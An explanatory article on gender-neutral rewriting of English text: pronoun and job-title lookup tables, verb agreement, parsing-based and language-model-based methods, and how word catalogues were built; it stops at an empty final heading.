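# Gender-neutral rewriting of English text with lookup tables: pronouns, job titles and generic "man"

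## Gendered words in English and the idea of a replacement table

Gender-neutral rewriting means changing a text so that its wording no longer marks people as male or female, while the rest of its meaning stays the same. Writers do it by hand when they put "firefighter" for "fireman". A computer program can do it too, and the simplest kind relies on a lookup table, a fixed list that pairs each gendered word with a neutral replacement. The program goes through the text one word at a time. Wherever it finds a word from the first column, it puts in the word from the second. The appendix to *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* (2023) contains tables of this sort, and part of them looks like this:

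| Gendered words | Neutral replacement |
|---|---|
| he, she | they |
| him, her | them |
| his, her | their |
| chairman, chairwoman | chairperson |
| policeman, policewoman | police officer |
| steward, stewardess | flight attendant |
| headmaster, headmistress | principal |

"Her" appears in two rows, so a program needs some grammar as well as a table to choose between "them" and "their". Larger systems add that grammar, but most start from a list like this one.

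### Where English marks gender

English marks gender in fairly few places. In its guidelines on gender-neutral language, the European Parliament (2018) groups English with Danish and Swedish as languages in which most nouns for people are neutral and pronouns mark gender. In German, every noun has a grammatical gender, and according to the guidelines, widely accepted neutral forms are almost impossible to create. Finnish has no gendered pronouns and needs little rewriting. A word list is therefore more useful in English than in many other languages.

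The gendered pronouns in English are third-person singular: "he", "him", "his" and "himself", and "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". The usual neutral replacement is singular "they", meaning "they", "them", "their" and "theirs" for one person. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) distinguishes its use for nobody in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt", from its use for a specific person, as in "Judith Butler defended their stance". A rewriter produces both, but only the second raises the question of what the person would want.

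Gender-marked job titles are those whose form signals sex. Many end in "-man" or "-woman", and the masculine forms are far more common in print. In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) searched a sample of web text containing 200 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They found "spokesman" 44,004 times and "spokeswoman" 14,044 times, while "policeman" appeared 3,015 times and "policewoman" 151 times. Other titles mark women with an ending such as "-ess" or "-ette", as in "actress" and "usherette". The shorter form can often be used for everyone, as "actor" now is. Writers also add gender to titles that have none, as in "lady lawyer" or "male nurse", and deleting the added word makes these titles neutral again.

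Courtesy titles mark gender too. "Mrs" and "Miss" traditionally show whether a woman is married, which "Mr" does not do for a man. The European Parliament advises using "Ms" unless a woman is known to want "Mrs" or "Miss", and advises "Dr" and "Professor" for both sexes.

Generic "man" is a different case, because the form is masculine but the writer means everybody, as in "mankind", "manpower" and "man-made". Generic "he" works the same way. The American Philosophical Association's *Guidelines for Non-Sexist Use of Language* treat every generic use of "man" or "he" as a problem, not only those where a reader cannot tell whether the writer means men or people.

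Other words, such as "mother" and "king", include a sex in their definitions. Only some word lists cover them. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) includes family terms and royalty in the lists it uses to count gendered words in model output, which have 139 masculine and 127 feminine entries. *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) has a noun list of about a dozen entries, nearly all job titles.

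### Neutralising and swapping

Sun and colleagues illustrate neutral rewriting with the sentence "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up." The neutral version is "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up." Gender swapping, which replaces masculine words with feminine ones and vice versa, would give "Her dream is to be a firewoman when she grows up."

Swapping has its own history as a way of preparing data for machine learning. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, called their version counterfactual data augmentation. They used a two-way dictionary of pairs such as he:she, actor:actress and king:queen. For every example in a data set, their method adds a copy with the gendered words swapped and keeps the original. Write D for the data set, x for a text, y for the correct answer that goes with it, and c for the swapping operation.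 The enlarged data set is then

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}.

Both copies have the same answer y, since the correct answer should not depend on the gender of the words. In an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019), "the woman cleaned the kitchen" stays in the data and "the man cleaned the kitchen" is added. Training on both sentences gives a model no basis for associating kitchens with women.

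Swapping balances the gendered words, whereas neutralising removes them. Swapping is grammatically simpler, because "she grows" is as correct as "he grows", while "they" requires "grow". But swapping can produce nonsense. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, gives the example of "she gave birth" becoming "he gave birth". Neutralising would produce "they gave birth", which is vague but not false. Swapping can also produce falsehoods about real people, so Lu and colleagues left a gendered word unchanged when it referred to someone named in the text, such as "queen" for Queen Elizabeth.

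Swapping also assumes that everyone is either male or female. Bartl and Leavy say neutralisation is the most common strategy in English because neutral nouns can refer to people of any gender. The argument for neutralising is weaker if readers or models still take the neutral word to mean a man, because the imbalance would remain and be harder to see. Researchers still use swapping. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) applies it to news text, pairing "the guy programmed at his computer" with a sentence about a woman at her computer.

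### Where the word lists came from

The replacement words are older than the programs that use them. Feminist linguists have argued since the 1970s for changes to English vocabulary that would reduce stereotyping and the use of masculine words as the default. Casey Miller and Kate Swift's *The handbook of nonsexist writing* (1980) made such advice practical with substitutes for words and phrases and examples of rewriting. The Christian Science Monitor's review that July, *Taking aim at sexism lurking behind words* (1980), gave singular "they" as its example of an unworkable idea, though the reviewer thought Miller and Swift made an interesting case by pointing out that "you" was once only plural.

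Institutions then wrote their own guides. The American Psychological Association, whose style manual many academic journals follow, set out its advice in *General Guidelines for Reducing Bias* as two columns headed "Problematic" and "Preferred". This is almost a lookup table, except that the second column often holds several options. The options for "manpower" are "workforce", "personnel", "workers" and "human resources". A sentence about a client and "his counseling" has four rewrites, none of which uses singular "they". The European Commission's translators included a section on gender-neutral language in their English style guide in 1998 (López-Medel, 2023, *The Directorate-General for Translation's gender-neutral English guidelines (1998-2022)*). The European Parliament adopted its multilingual guidelines ten years later.

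These guides are written for people and rely on their judgement. The European Parliament's list of job titles is non-binding and has exceptions. It replaces "policeman" with "police officer" unless the officer's gender is relevant, and it keeps "fisherman" because "fisher" is not widely accepted. In place of "he", the Parliament prefers a plural or no pronoun, and it says singular "they" "may be considered acceptable". The Government of Canada's *Inclusionary*, another list of gendered words and alternatives, comes with a warning that some of its solutions will not suit every context.

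Much of this is lost when a guide becomes a table, because the program needs one answer for each word. In *NeuTral Rewriter*, Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021) followed the European Parliament in choosing which nouns to cover. But their program changes "chairman" to "chairperson", which the Parliament's advice on English tells writers to avoid, saying that people had tended to use it only for women. The program also changes "waitress" to "server", although the Parliament says that nobody has successfully proposed a neutral term. Neither choice is unreasonable, but both show that a table records somebody's decisions about contested words, which a program then applies everywhere.

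Software that checks text against a list of sexist terms goes back at least to the early 1980s. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, developed the Writer's Workbench, a set of programs for revising prose. One of them, "diction", searched a document for wordy or misused phrases. According to *The UNIX Writer's Workbench Software* (Macdonald, 1983), the then-latest version of diction's dictionary also contained "some phrases that may reflect a sexual bias". The program printed each sentence that contained a listed phrase, marked the phrase with stars and brackets, and recommended substitutes. Users could add terms to the list or suppress them.

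*Writers Workbench*, a mailing-list post by sde (1984), reproduces a manual page that names a separate program called "sexist", which came later or perhaps already existed. Another user, Rowley (1983), in *what Writer's Workbench(tm) considers sexist*, gathered from asking around that the software looked for gender-specific words, including "man" and "woman", and suggested replacements. He could not find out what it did with pronouns. His account is second-hand, though it fits Macdonald's. The important difference from a modern rewriter is that "diction" left the decision to the author.

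### Language models and the text they learn from

More recent interest in these tables comes largely from work on language models. A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a sentence and estimates how likely each word is to come next. It can write by picking a likely word, adding it to the sentence and repeating. Some models, such as Google's BERT, instead fill in words hidden within a text. The estimates come from training on a large collection of text, called training data. The model predicts words in that text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually occur there more probable.

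A model trained this way picks up associations between words along with grammar and facts. Lu and colleagues show how to measure these associations by comparing the probability of an occupation after "He is a" with its probability after "She is a". In their example, the natural logarithm of the probability of "doctor" is −9.72 after "he" and −9.77 after "she", which makes "doctor" about 5% more likely after "he". "Nurse" is about 2% more likely after "she". Both gaps are small but match the stereotypes, and by Lu and colleagues' definition an unbiased model would have no gap.

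Bartl and Leavy reason that if the associations come from the text, changing the text might change them. They assume that sexist language in training data is one source of bias in models. They would expect a model trained on a lot of it to favour stereotyped phrases, to choose masculine expressions over neutral ones and to treat gender as binary. Neutral words are meant to reduce these effects. A chairman and a chairwoman do the same job, but a model may learn different things about each word. If "chairperson" replaces both, whatever the model learns about the job attaches to a single word.

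This argument is plausible but incomplete, because names, topics and descriptions can carry the same associations even when the pronouns and job titles are neutral. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories written by AI, cites recent work suggesting that apparent neutrality does not necessarily bring equitable representation.

Rewriting all the text used to train a large model and then retraining the model from scratch would be very expensive. Researchers therefore often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Bartl and Leavy collected about 250 million tokens of text but lacked the computing resources to fine-tune on all of it, so they used about 514,000 tokens, made up of lines in which they had replaced a word. They cite earlier research in which bias in the fine-tuning data influenced a model's later behaviour more than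 bias in the original training data, which gave them reason to expect results from such a small set.

Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026), in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, fine-tuned a model to turn gendered sentences into neutral ones for a research competition. Their example of the task is still a one-word replacement, "fireman" to "firefighter".

### Two uses of rewriting

Developers can apply a rewriter to a language model's training data or to its output. Rewriting the training data is meant to change what the model learns. If it works, the effect should extend to tasks in which no gendered word appears, such as guessing which of two people in a story is the engineer. Vanmassenhove and colleagues also mention using rewriting to hide the gender of the people who wrote or appear in a text from systems that profile users automatically.

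Rewriting a model's output changes what a reader sees without changing the model. The clearest case is translation. Vanmassenhove and colleagues give an Armenian sentence that could mean he, she or they opened the door, because its pronoun has no gender. In May 2021, Bing and Google Translate gave them only "he". A rewriter could offer "they" as an alternative. Sun and colleagues also had in mind writing assistants, which might suggest neutral wording to someone writing a job advertisement. Their broader aim was to let people choose the pronouns that software uses for them, and they warned against systems that guess a person's pronouns.

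The two uses have different aims and so need different tests. Accuracy benchmarks check whether the rewriting is correct by comparing a program's output with sentences that people have neutralised by hand. Finding out whether the rewriting does any good takes other tests. For the first use, researchers train models on rewritten text and measure whether the models' stereotyped associations shrink. Both uses also assume that a neutral word is understood neutrally, which can be tested on models and human readers. Observing deployed tools can show what wording they actually suggest or produce outside the laboratory. Whether a program ought to remove gender from a sentence about a particular person, who may have firm views on the matter, is an ethical question, although evidence about how people react to such sentences bears on it.

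## Replacing pronouns: ambiguous forms and verb agreement

Replacing pronouns raises two grammatical problems. Some gendered pronouns have two possible neutral equivalents, and "they" takes a different verb form from "he" and "she". The rewriters published in 2021 by Sun and colleagues and by Vanmassenhove and colleagues both add grammar software to a lookup table, but use the software differently.

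### The pronoun table

The full table is short, but "her" and "his" each need two rows.

| Gendered form | Neutral form | Example after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| he, she | they | They left early. |
| him | them | I saw them. |
| her (object) | them | This pen belongs to them. |
| her (before a noun) | their | This is their pen. |
| his (before a noun) | their | Their bike is better than mine. |
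| his (standing alone) | theirs | My poem is shorter than theirs. |
| hers | theirs | The red coat is theirs. |
| himself, herself | themselves or themself | They taught themselves to swim. |

Both "her" and "his" are ambiguous, since "her" can correspond to "him" or "his", and "his" to "her" or "hers". The ambiguity of "her" comes up far more often, because sentences like "I saw her" are common and standalone possessives are rare. A rewriter therefore has more chances to make mistakes in text about women. Sun and colleagues noticed that their algorithm made more mistakes on feminine sentences than on masculine ones, and that "her" was one of the difficulties.

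The neutral forms do not overlap in this way. Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft used this in *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English*. They wanted to show readers of a translation feminine, masculine and neutral versions side by side. To turn "The teacher compared my poem with one of his" into its feminine version, a program has to choose between "her" and "hers". Their program first makes the neutral version, which ends in "one of theirs", and "theirs" can only correspond to "hers". Once the neutral sentence is right, a table is enough to produce the other two versions.

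Researchers now also put such tables in prompts for language models. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* includes a prompt that lists replacements and asks a model to rewrite a sentence. The list pairs "her" with "them" but not with "their", so a program that followed it literally would turn "her pen" into "them pen". A language model can usually tell from the surrounding words when "their" is correct.

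The last row of the table involves a choice of style between "themselves", which is familiar but looks plural, and "themself", which looks singular but strikes some readers as a mistake. Merriam-Webster's *themself* dates the word to the 15th century and says that "themselves" had almost replaced it by the late 16th, though the use of "themself" has recently increased. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Chicago Style for the Singular They* (2017) allowed "themself" but noted that some people would prefer "themselves". According to ABA Journal's *Legal Writing*, the manual's next edition fully accepts singular "they", including "themself". Out's *The American Psychological Association has endorsed the use of the singular "they"* (2019) reports that the association accepts both forms.

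Developers have also chosen different reflexive forms. Rarrick and colleagues use "themselves", while Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023), at Grammarly, chose "themself" in *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*. They were preparing training sentences for grammar correctors that tended to treat "they" as plural, for example by changing "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists". "Themself" was rare in the existing training data, and the researchers expected it to make the singular meaning clearer. For a program that rewrites ordinary prose, "themselves" is probably the safer default, because fewer readers will find it odd.

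### Tagging and parsing

A program needs information about the rest of the sentence to choose between two neutral forms. A part-of-speech tagger provides some of it by labelling each word with a category such as noun, verb or pronoun. *Linguistic Features*, part of the documentation for the widely used language-processing library spaCy, describes the tagger as a statistical model that learns from labelled examples. The model can learn, for instance, that the word after "the" is most likely a noun.

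Many taggers use the codes of the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that linguists labelled by hand. The relevant codes here are PRP for a personal pronoun, PRP$ for a possessive pronoun, VBZ for a present-tense verb in the third-person singular, such as "grows", and VBD for a past-tense verb.

A dependency parser links the words of a sentence into a tree. Every word except the root, which is usually the main verb, attaches to another word, called its head, and a label on the link gives the grammatical relation. In a spaCy example that begins "Apple is looking at buying", "looking" is the root, "Apple" attaches to it as its subject, and "is" attaches to it as an auxiliary, or helping verb. In another example, "their" attaches to "requests" as a possessive. A rewriter can follow the subject link from "she" to its verb, and use the possessive link to tell whether "her" modifies a noun.

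Both tools can make wrong predictions, most often on constructions that were rare in their training data. Universal Dependencies is a project that publishes grammatically labelled text in many languages. Its *UD English Pronouns* reports that in October 2019 widely used parsers, including those of Amazon, Google and Stanford, mislabelled "hers" as a noun or an adjective. The word occurred only three times in all of the project's data. This error does little harm to a rewriter, because "hers" becomes "theirs" whatever its label. The label does matter for "his" standing alone, which belongs to the same neglected group, because the rewriter has to choose between "their" and "theirs".

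### Choosing between "them", "their" and "theirs"

A table that gives each pronoun a single replacement can't handle "her" correctly. *NL-Augmenter* (2021), a collection of programs for altering text, includes the example "She had her friends tell her about the event", which becomes "They had their friends tell them about the event". The first "her" changes to "their" and the second to "them".

Sun and colleagues solve this by trial. Their program writes out the sentence with each possible neutral form and asks GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, how probable each version is. The measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. For a sentence of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, it is

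perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it, and the sum runs over all n tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. The program keeps the version with the lowest value.

The sentence "This is her pen" has two candidate rewrites, "This is their pen" and "This is them pen". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and "This is them" is a perfectly good beginning, but "pen" is very unlikely to follow it, which raises the perplexity of the whole sentence. A sentence with k ambiguous pronouns has 2ᵏ candidates, so two pronouns give four and five give 32. For most sentences, scoring every candidate takes little computation.

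This method needs no hand-written rule to tell the cases apart, but it assumes that the more probable sentence is correct. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-2 sometimes gave the wrong version a lower perplexity.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues use grammatical labels instead. They run the sentence through Stanza, a set of language-analysis tools from Stanford University that includes a tagger and a parser. The tag is enough to replace "her", which becomes "their" when it is a possessive (tagged PRP$) and "them" when it is an object (tagged PRP). Universal Dependencies' *Poss* also counts "her" as possessive only if it has the tag PRP$.

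"His" is possessive in both of its uses, so knowing that it is possessive isn't enough to choose between "their" and "theirs". Vanmassenhove and colleagues therefore use the parser for this word. In "his bike", the pronoun attaches to "bike" and becomes "their". In "one of his", it has no noun to attach to and becomes "theirs".

LangCheck, an open-source Python library for testing language-model applications, uses a part-of-speech tagger instead of a parser. It replaces "his" with the form used before a noun if the tag is PRP$, and with the stand-alone form otherwise. This is simpler and faster than parsing, but it relies on the tagger to label the rare stand-alone "his" correctly.

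Tags can also fail on "her". "He saw her run fast" should become "They saw them run fast". But "run" can also be a noun, as in "her run", so the tagger may take "her" for a possessive, and the program then produces "They saw their run fast". Comparing the two complete sentences ought to work better, because "fast" fits badly after the noun "run", but the program can't make that comparison if a wrong tag has already ruled out "them".

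Larger language models can do the whole job from an instruction. Rarrick and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was current in 2023, to change only gendered pronouns, replacing them with singular "they". It handled most sentences well but made some mistakes that a lookup table could not. It turned "She saw her play baseball" into "They saw themselves play baseball", which merges two people into one. It also changed "I have never heard of him" to "I had never heard of them", changing the verb tense despite the instruction. Current models are much stronger, so these examples are more useful for knowing what to check for than for judging what models can do now.

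### Making the verbs agree

Singular "they" takes a plural verb, as singular "you" does. The Chicago Manual of Style gives the example "they have a degree in molecular biology", and the American Psychological Association requires "they are", not "they is". English verbs have few endings, so the list of verb changes is short.

| With "he" or "she" | With "they" |
|---|---|
| grows, sings, watches | grow, sing, watch |
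| is | are |
| was | were |
| has | have |
| does | do |
| 's meaning "is" (she's tired) | 're (they're tired) |
| 's meaning "has" (she's left) | 've (they've left) |

Other past-tense verbs stay the same, and so do "can", "will" and "must". In the present tense, every verb except "be" takes its dictionary form after "they", and libraries such as spaCy can supply that form. Most of the difficulty is in identifying which verbs should change.

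In "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up", "grows" becomes "grow" because its subject changes from "he" to "they". The verb "is" stays the same because its subject, "dream", is still singular after rewriting. A program that made every verb plural would write "Their dream are".

Sun and colleagues' program parses the original sentence with spaCy, marks the verbs that have "he" or "she" as their subject, and converts those to the plural with a list of rules. Word order matters less because the program works on the parse tree. In "Does she know what happened to her friend?", the verb that has to change comes before its subject, but "does" and "she" both attach to "know" in the tree, so the program can connect them. The output is "Do they know what happened to their friend?", where "know" stays the same because the auxiliary shows the agreement. A rule that checked only the word after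 "they" would leave "Does they know". GPT-3.5 made this mistake in the test by Rarrick and colleagues, writing "Does they come here every week?"

Verbs joined by "and" are harder. In "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark", the parser attaches "she" only to "sings" and attaches "dances" to "sings" as a second verb. The program has to follow that link too and check that the second verb has no subject of its own. In "She sings and the dog dances", "dances" stays singular because its subject is "the dog".

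Even with correct rules, the result depends on the parser. The algorithm by Sun and colleagues turned the shower sentence into "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark" because the parser had given "dances" the wrong part of speech. The word can also be a plural noun, which would need no agreement. Their neural rewriter, a model trained on sentences that the algorithm had rewritten, handled this sentence correctly. Evidently a model can learn the general pattern from examples without copying every mistake in them.

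Vanmassenhove and colleagues work in the opposite order. Their program replaces the pronouns first, which produces sentences like "they grows", and then runs LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, to repair them. This saves a lot of work because people make the same mistake, and LanguageTool already has rules for it.

The drawback is that LanguageTool checks the sentence after "he" has become "they", when the program no longer has a record of which verbs belonged to "he". It has to identify them from a faulty sentence, whereas the original was grammatical and had a clear singular subject. It can find a mismatch easily when the verb directly follows "they", but less easily when the verb is further away. For example, "He works and works" becomes "They works and works", where only the first verb follows the pronoun and the second could be a noun. A general grammar checker may also alter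 mistakes that were already in the text, unless the developer switches off every rule except those for agreement.

The contraction "'s" causes trouble for both orders of work because it can mean "is" or "has". "He's worked hard" means "he has worked hard", so the neutral version is "They've worked hard", but a program that expands every "'s" to "is" would write "They're worked hard". Checking the form of the next verb would not help much, because "known" follows the contraction both in "He's known for his cakes" ("he is known") and in "He's known them for years" ("he has known"). Sun and colleagues treat "he's" as another ambiguous form, like "her", so that GPT-2 can compare "they're" with "they've" in the complete sentence.

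LangCheck replaces the pronouns and restores the capital letters but doesn't make the verbs agree, so "she sings" becomes "they sings". Developers use this function to test whether an application gives the same answer when the pronouns change. If the answer changes, the bad grammar may be the reason.

### One sentence, step by step

The sentence "She runs her bakery alone and says it suits her" contains most of these problems. A program that follows the method of Sun and colleagues would treat it like this:

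1. Parse the original. "She" is the subject of "runs". "Says" attaches to "runs" and has no subject of its own, so it also belongs to "she". The subject of "suits" is "it".
2. Replace the pronoun that has a single neutral form. This gives "They runs her bakery alone and says it suits her."
3. Make the marked verbs plural and leave "suits" alone. This gives "They run her bakery alone and say it suits her."
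4. Write out the four combinations of "their" and "them" for the two uses of "her", and calculate the perplexity of each.
5. Keep the lowest, which should be "They run their bakery alone and say it suits them."

With the method of Vanmassenhove and colleagues, Stanza would tag the first "her" as PRP$ and the second as PRP. The program would then produce "They runs their bakery alone and says it suits them" and pass it to LanguageTool, which would have to correct "runs" and "says" without changing "suits". "Says" is the most likely to go wrong because five words separate it from "They".

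Plain find-and-replace can replace "her" with only one word. Take the sentence "She runs her bakery alone and says it suits her." If the replacement is "their", the result is "They runs their bakery alone and says it suits their." If it is "them", the result is "They runs them bakery alone and says it suits them." Each result has one wrong pronoun and two verbs that don't agree with "they".

The pseudocode below combines the parse-tree treatment of verbs with a parser-based choice for "her" and "his".

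```
parse the original sentence

for each "he" or "she" that is the subject of a verb:
    take that verb, and any verb joined to it
        that has no subject of its own
    for each of these verbs:
        if it has an auxiliary, make the first auxiliary plural
        otherwise make the verb itself plural

for each pronoun:
    he, she           -> they
    him               -> them
    hers              -> theirs
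    himself, herself  -> themselves
    her               -> their if attached to a noun as a
                         possessive, otherwise them
    his               -> their if attached to a noun as a
                         possessive, otherwise theirs

to make a verb plural:
    is -> are, was -> were, has -> have, does -> do
    's -> 're if it means "is", 've if it means "has"
    other present-tense verb in -s -> dictionary form
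    anything else -> no change
```

### Two people, one pronoun

A grammatically correct rewrite can still lose meaning when a sentence mentions two people. Rarrick and colleagues give the example "She gave him her umbrella", which becomes "They gave them their umbrella". Readers can no longer tell that the umbrella belonged to the woman.

"She gave him his umbrella" and "He gave her her umbrella" both become "They gave them their umbrella." The giver, the receiver and the owner can each be masculine or feminine, so eight sentences have the same neutral form. A program that has only the neutral sentence cannot work out which of the eight it came from. Better tagging or parsing would not help, because the table gives "he" and "she" the same replacement.

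The verb doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. In "She told the guests she was leaving", "was" shows that one person was leaving. The rewritten sentence, "They told the guests they were leaving", could mean that the speaker, the guests or everyone was leaving. Other sentences in the text will often make this clear, though a rewriter that neutralises those too may remove some of the clues.

Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving such sentences out. They searched 100 million Wikipedia sentences and kept the roughly 15 million that contained either feminine pronouns ("she, her, hers, herself") or masculine ones ("he, him, his, himself"), but not both. In the description published with their neural rewriter, they warn that it is unsuitable for general text unless someone first selects sentences about a single person. This is a serious restriction for rewriting whole articles, since few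 articles mention only one person at a time.

The filter is also approximate, because it checks pronouns and ignores names and nouns. "Tom told Mary that she was late" contains only a feminine pronoun and would pass, but its neutral version, "Tom told Mary that they were late", no longer shows who was late. "He told him that he was late" would also pass, but rewriting it loses less information because the original was already unclear.

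Another solution is to neutralise the pronouns for only one person. "They gave him their umbrella" and "She gave them her umbrella" both keep the owner clear. Rarrick and colleagues explain that this is harder to program because it requires coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person. If everybody in the sentence becomes "they", the program can replace every pronoun without this step.

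Translation sometimes requires this separate treatment. In *GATE X-E*, Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite English translations while consulting the original sentence. In one of their Turkish examples, a father leaves his child a car. The Turkish word for "father" shows his sex, but nothing shows the sex of the child. The correct neutral translation is "Their father left them the car in his will", which keeps "his" to make clear whose will it was. If a rewriter also changed "father" to "parent", the sentence would become "Their parent left them the car in their will", and the reader would have to guess whose will was meant.

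Lund and colleagues use coreference resolution to decide whether to rewrite a pronoun. Their program looks for the antecedent, the word or phrase the pronoun refers to, and replaces the pronoun only if it finds a singular one. They point out that the 2021 methods can produce sentences in which "they" reads most naturally as plural. For example, "He works hard" becomes "They work hard", which no longer suggests one person. The program does replace the pronoun in "The baker says he works hard", because "the baker" is singular and "The baker says they work hard" can still refer to one person. This approach leaves many gendered pronouns in place. That did not matter to Lund and colleagues, who needed only a sample of clear sentences for training, but it would matter to someone who wanted a whole document in neutral language.

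## Replacing job titles and words built on "man"

Replacing gendered nouns requires fewer grammatical changes than replacing pronouns. "Firefighter" takes the same verb forms as "fireman", so a program can usually swap in the new word and leave the rest of the sentence alone. The hard part is making the list, because English has only a few gendered pronouns but hundreds of gendered nouns, and somebody has to find them and choose a replacement for each.

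### What the noun tables contain

Most entries in the list by Vanmassenhove and colleagues are paired job titles, such as "postman" and "postwoman", which both become "mail carrier". A pair takes four entries because the plurals need their own. *Matriarchy Classics* (Draelos, 2026) describes a program that swaps the genders in novels. An early version listed only singular nouns and added "s" automatically, which produced words like "mans". The final table has more than 930 entries, including a separate one for every plural and possessive.

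Feminine forms work differently, because only the feminine word in each pair changes. "Actress" becomes "actor", "poetess" becomes "poet" and "boss lady" becomes "boss".

For generic "man", Vanmassenhove and colleagues change "mankind" to "humankind", "man-made" to "human-made" and "layman" to "layperson". Some entries are whole phrases, such as "best man for the job", which becomes "best person for the job". Without the last three words, the entry would also change the best man at a wedding. But the phrase has to match exactly, so "the best man for the role" stays masculine. A shorter phrase matches more text but leads to more wrong replacements. For example, "average man" becomes "average person", which is right when the writer means anybody but wrong in "The average man shaves his face".

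A program has to look for long phrases before short ones, because once it has changed "man" to "person", it can no longer find "man and wife". Ayon and Adrita (2026), in *Detect Gendered Words in Text and Suggest Neutral Alternatives*, document a rewriting package for the programming language R that works in this order. Vanmassenhove and colleagues change "man and wife" to "husband and wife". This is an odd entry for a neutral table because it still marks one person as male and the other as female, although it treats them equally.

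"Man" can also be a verb, and *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI* (Bartl and Leavy, 2024) gives "to staff" as its neutral form. A program that made this change would need a part-of-speech tagger, as it does for "her", to avoid turning "the man at the door" into "the staff at the door".

### How long the list needs to be

Sun and colleagues print 11 entries in their appendix and say the list is far from complete. Vanmassenhove and colleagues have 91 pairs, and Bartl and Leavy have 692. All three totals count singulars and plurals separately. The dictionary in Ayon and Adrita's package has 208 rows, but these include pronouns and family terms.

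The totals exaggerate the practical difference, because a few words account for most of the gendered titles in ordinary text. Bartl and Leavy give frequencies for the ten most common nouns ending in "-man" in their sample of web text. These nouns occur 60,103 times in total, and "spokesman" accounts for 73% of that. The list by Sun and colleagues includes only two of the ten, "spokesman" and "policeman", but they make up 78% of the occurrences. The list by Vanmassenhove and colleagues includes five, which make up 94%. Many words in the longest catalogue are rare. For example, "ballgirl" and "papergirl" each appeared four times in 200 million tokens.

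A short list can cause a different problem if it covers only half of a pair. Sun and colleagues list "spokesman" but not "spokeswoman", which is by far the most common noun ending in "-woman". A program using this list would change "spokesman" to "spokesperson" but leave "spokeswoman" unchanged, so only the women's titles would still show gender. It would also change "chairman" to "chair" but leave "chairwoman" unchanged.

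### Building a catalogue of 692 pairs

Bartl and Leavy wanted a list that did not depend on which job titles happened to occur to somebody. They searched real text for affixes, meaning prefixes and suffixes, that mark gender. The work went like this:

1. They took a random sample of 200 million tokens from OpenWebText2, a collection of web text that developers have used to train language models. They searched it for singular nouns ending in "-man", "-manship", "-woman", "-womanship", "-boy" or "-girl", or beginning with "man-", "woman-", "boy-" or "girl-". They also checked the results by hand and threw out words such as "German" and "ramen", surnames such as "Zimmerman", misspellings such as "sopkesman", and inventions such as "heythereman".
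2. They looked up the remaining words in BabelNet, a large online dictionary that combines several sources, including Wikipedia. They dropped any word without an entry, mainly to get rid of slang and sexual terms. If a word with a hyphen had no entry, they tried it with a space.
3. They went through the list by hand again and removed words like "boycott" and names from popular culture, such as "Batgirl". Where they had a feminine word but not its masculine partner, they added the partner, as with "noblewoman" and "nobleman".
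4. They chose one neutral replacement for each word.
5. They generated the plurals with a Python library called inflect, checked them by hand and added them to the list.

The number of words fell by almost half between the first check and the third.

| Affix | After first check | After BabelNet | After final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| -man | 271 | 238 | 180 |
| -manship | 53 | 32 | 30 |
| -boy | 62 | 41 | 24 |
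| man- | 87 | 47 | 49 |
| boy- | 59 | 11 | 7 |
| all feminine affixes | 131 | 80 | 65 |
| Total | 663 | 449 | 355 |

Bartl and Leavy give the middle total as 417, but their rows add up to 449. Their subtotal for suffixes leaves out the 32 words in "-manship". They also give the final number as 353 in the text and 355 in the table. Neither error affects the finished catalogue.

In their search, Bartl and Leavy accepted words beginning with "man" only if a hyphen followed the prefix, because many ordinary words, such as "manager" and "mandate", also begin with those letters. This rule excludes the one-word spellings of "mankind" and "manpower", two of the best-known examples of generic "man". To rewrite text, they also used the list by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, which supplied "mankind" but not "manpower".

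They formed the neutral words in four main ways:

- A new ending. "Chairman" becomes "chairperson" and "crewman" becomes "crew member".
- A synonym. "Hitman" becomes "assassin".
- A noun made from the verb in the word. "Huntsman" becomes "hunter".
- No prefix. "Man-crush" becomes "crush".

They used an established English word where one existed, such as "firefighter" or "police officer". They agreed on the replacements by discussion and did not mean them as a standard for anyone else.

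### What the search found about English

Of the 355 words in the final table, 65 (18%) have a feminine affix. The share was already only 20% after the first check, and adding masculine partners by hand lowered it slightly. Bartl and Leavy take the low share as evidence that English text over-represents men, and suggest that this could be one reason language models favor masculine forms.

The share depends on the affixes they chose, which did not include "-ess" or "-ette". Counting words such as "actress", "waitress" and "hostess" would have raised the feminine share. The figure also counts each word once, however often people use it, so it describes the vocabulary rather than how much people write about women.

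The word frequencies are stronger evidence, at least for job titles. "Congressman" appeared 4,551 times and "congresswoman" 419 times, a ratio of 11 to 1. For "businessman" and "businesswoman" the ratio was 17 to 1. Part of this imbalance reflects who held these jobs, not how people wrote about them. Outside work, the imbalance can reverse. "Girlfriend" appeared 7,442 times and "boyfriend" 5,333. The counts may also be incomplete. "Chairman" is missing from the ten most common nouns ending in "-man", although "chairmanship", which must be much rarer, appeared 693 times. Bartl and Leavy do not explain the omission.

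### False matches and names

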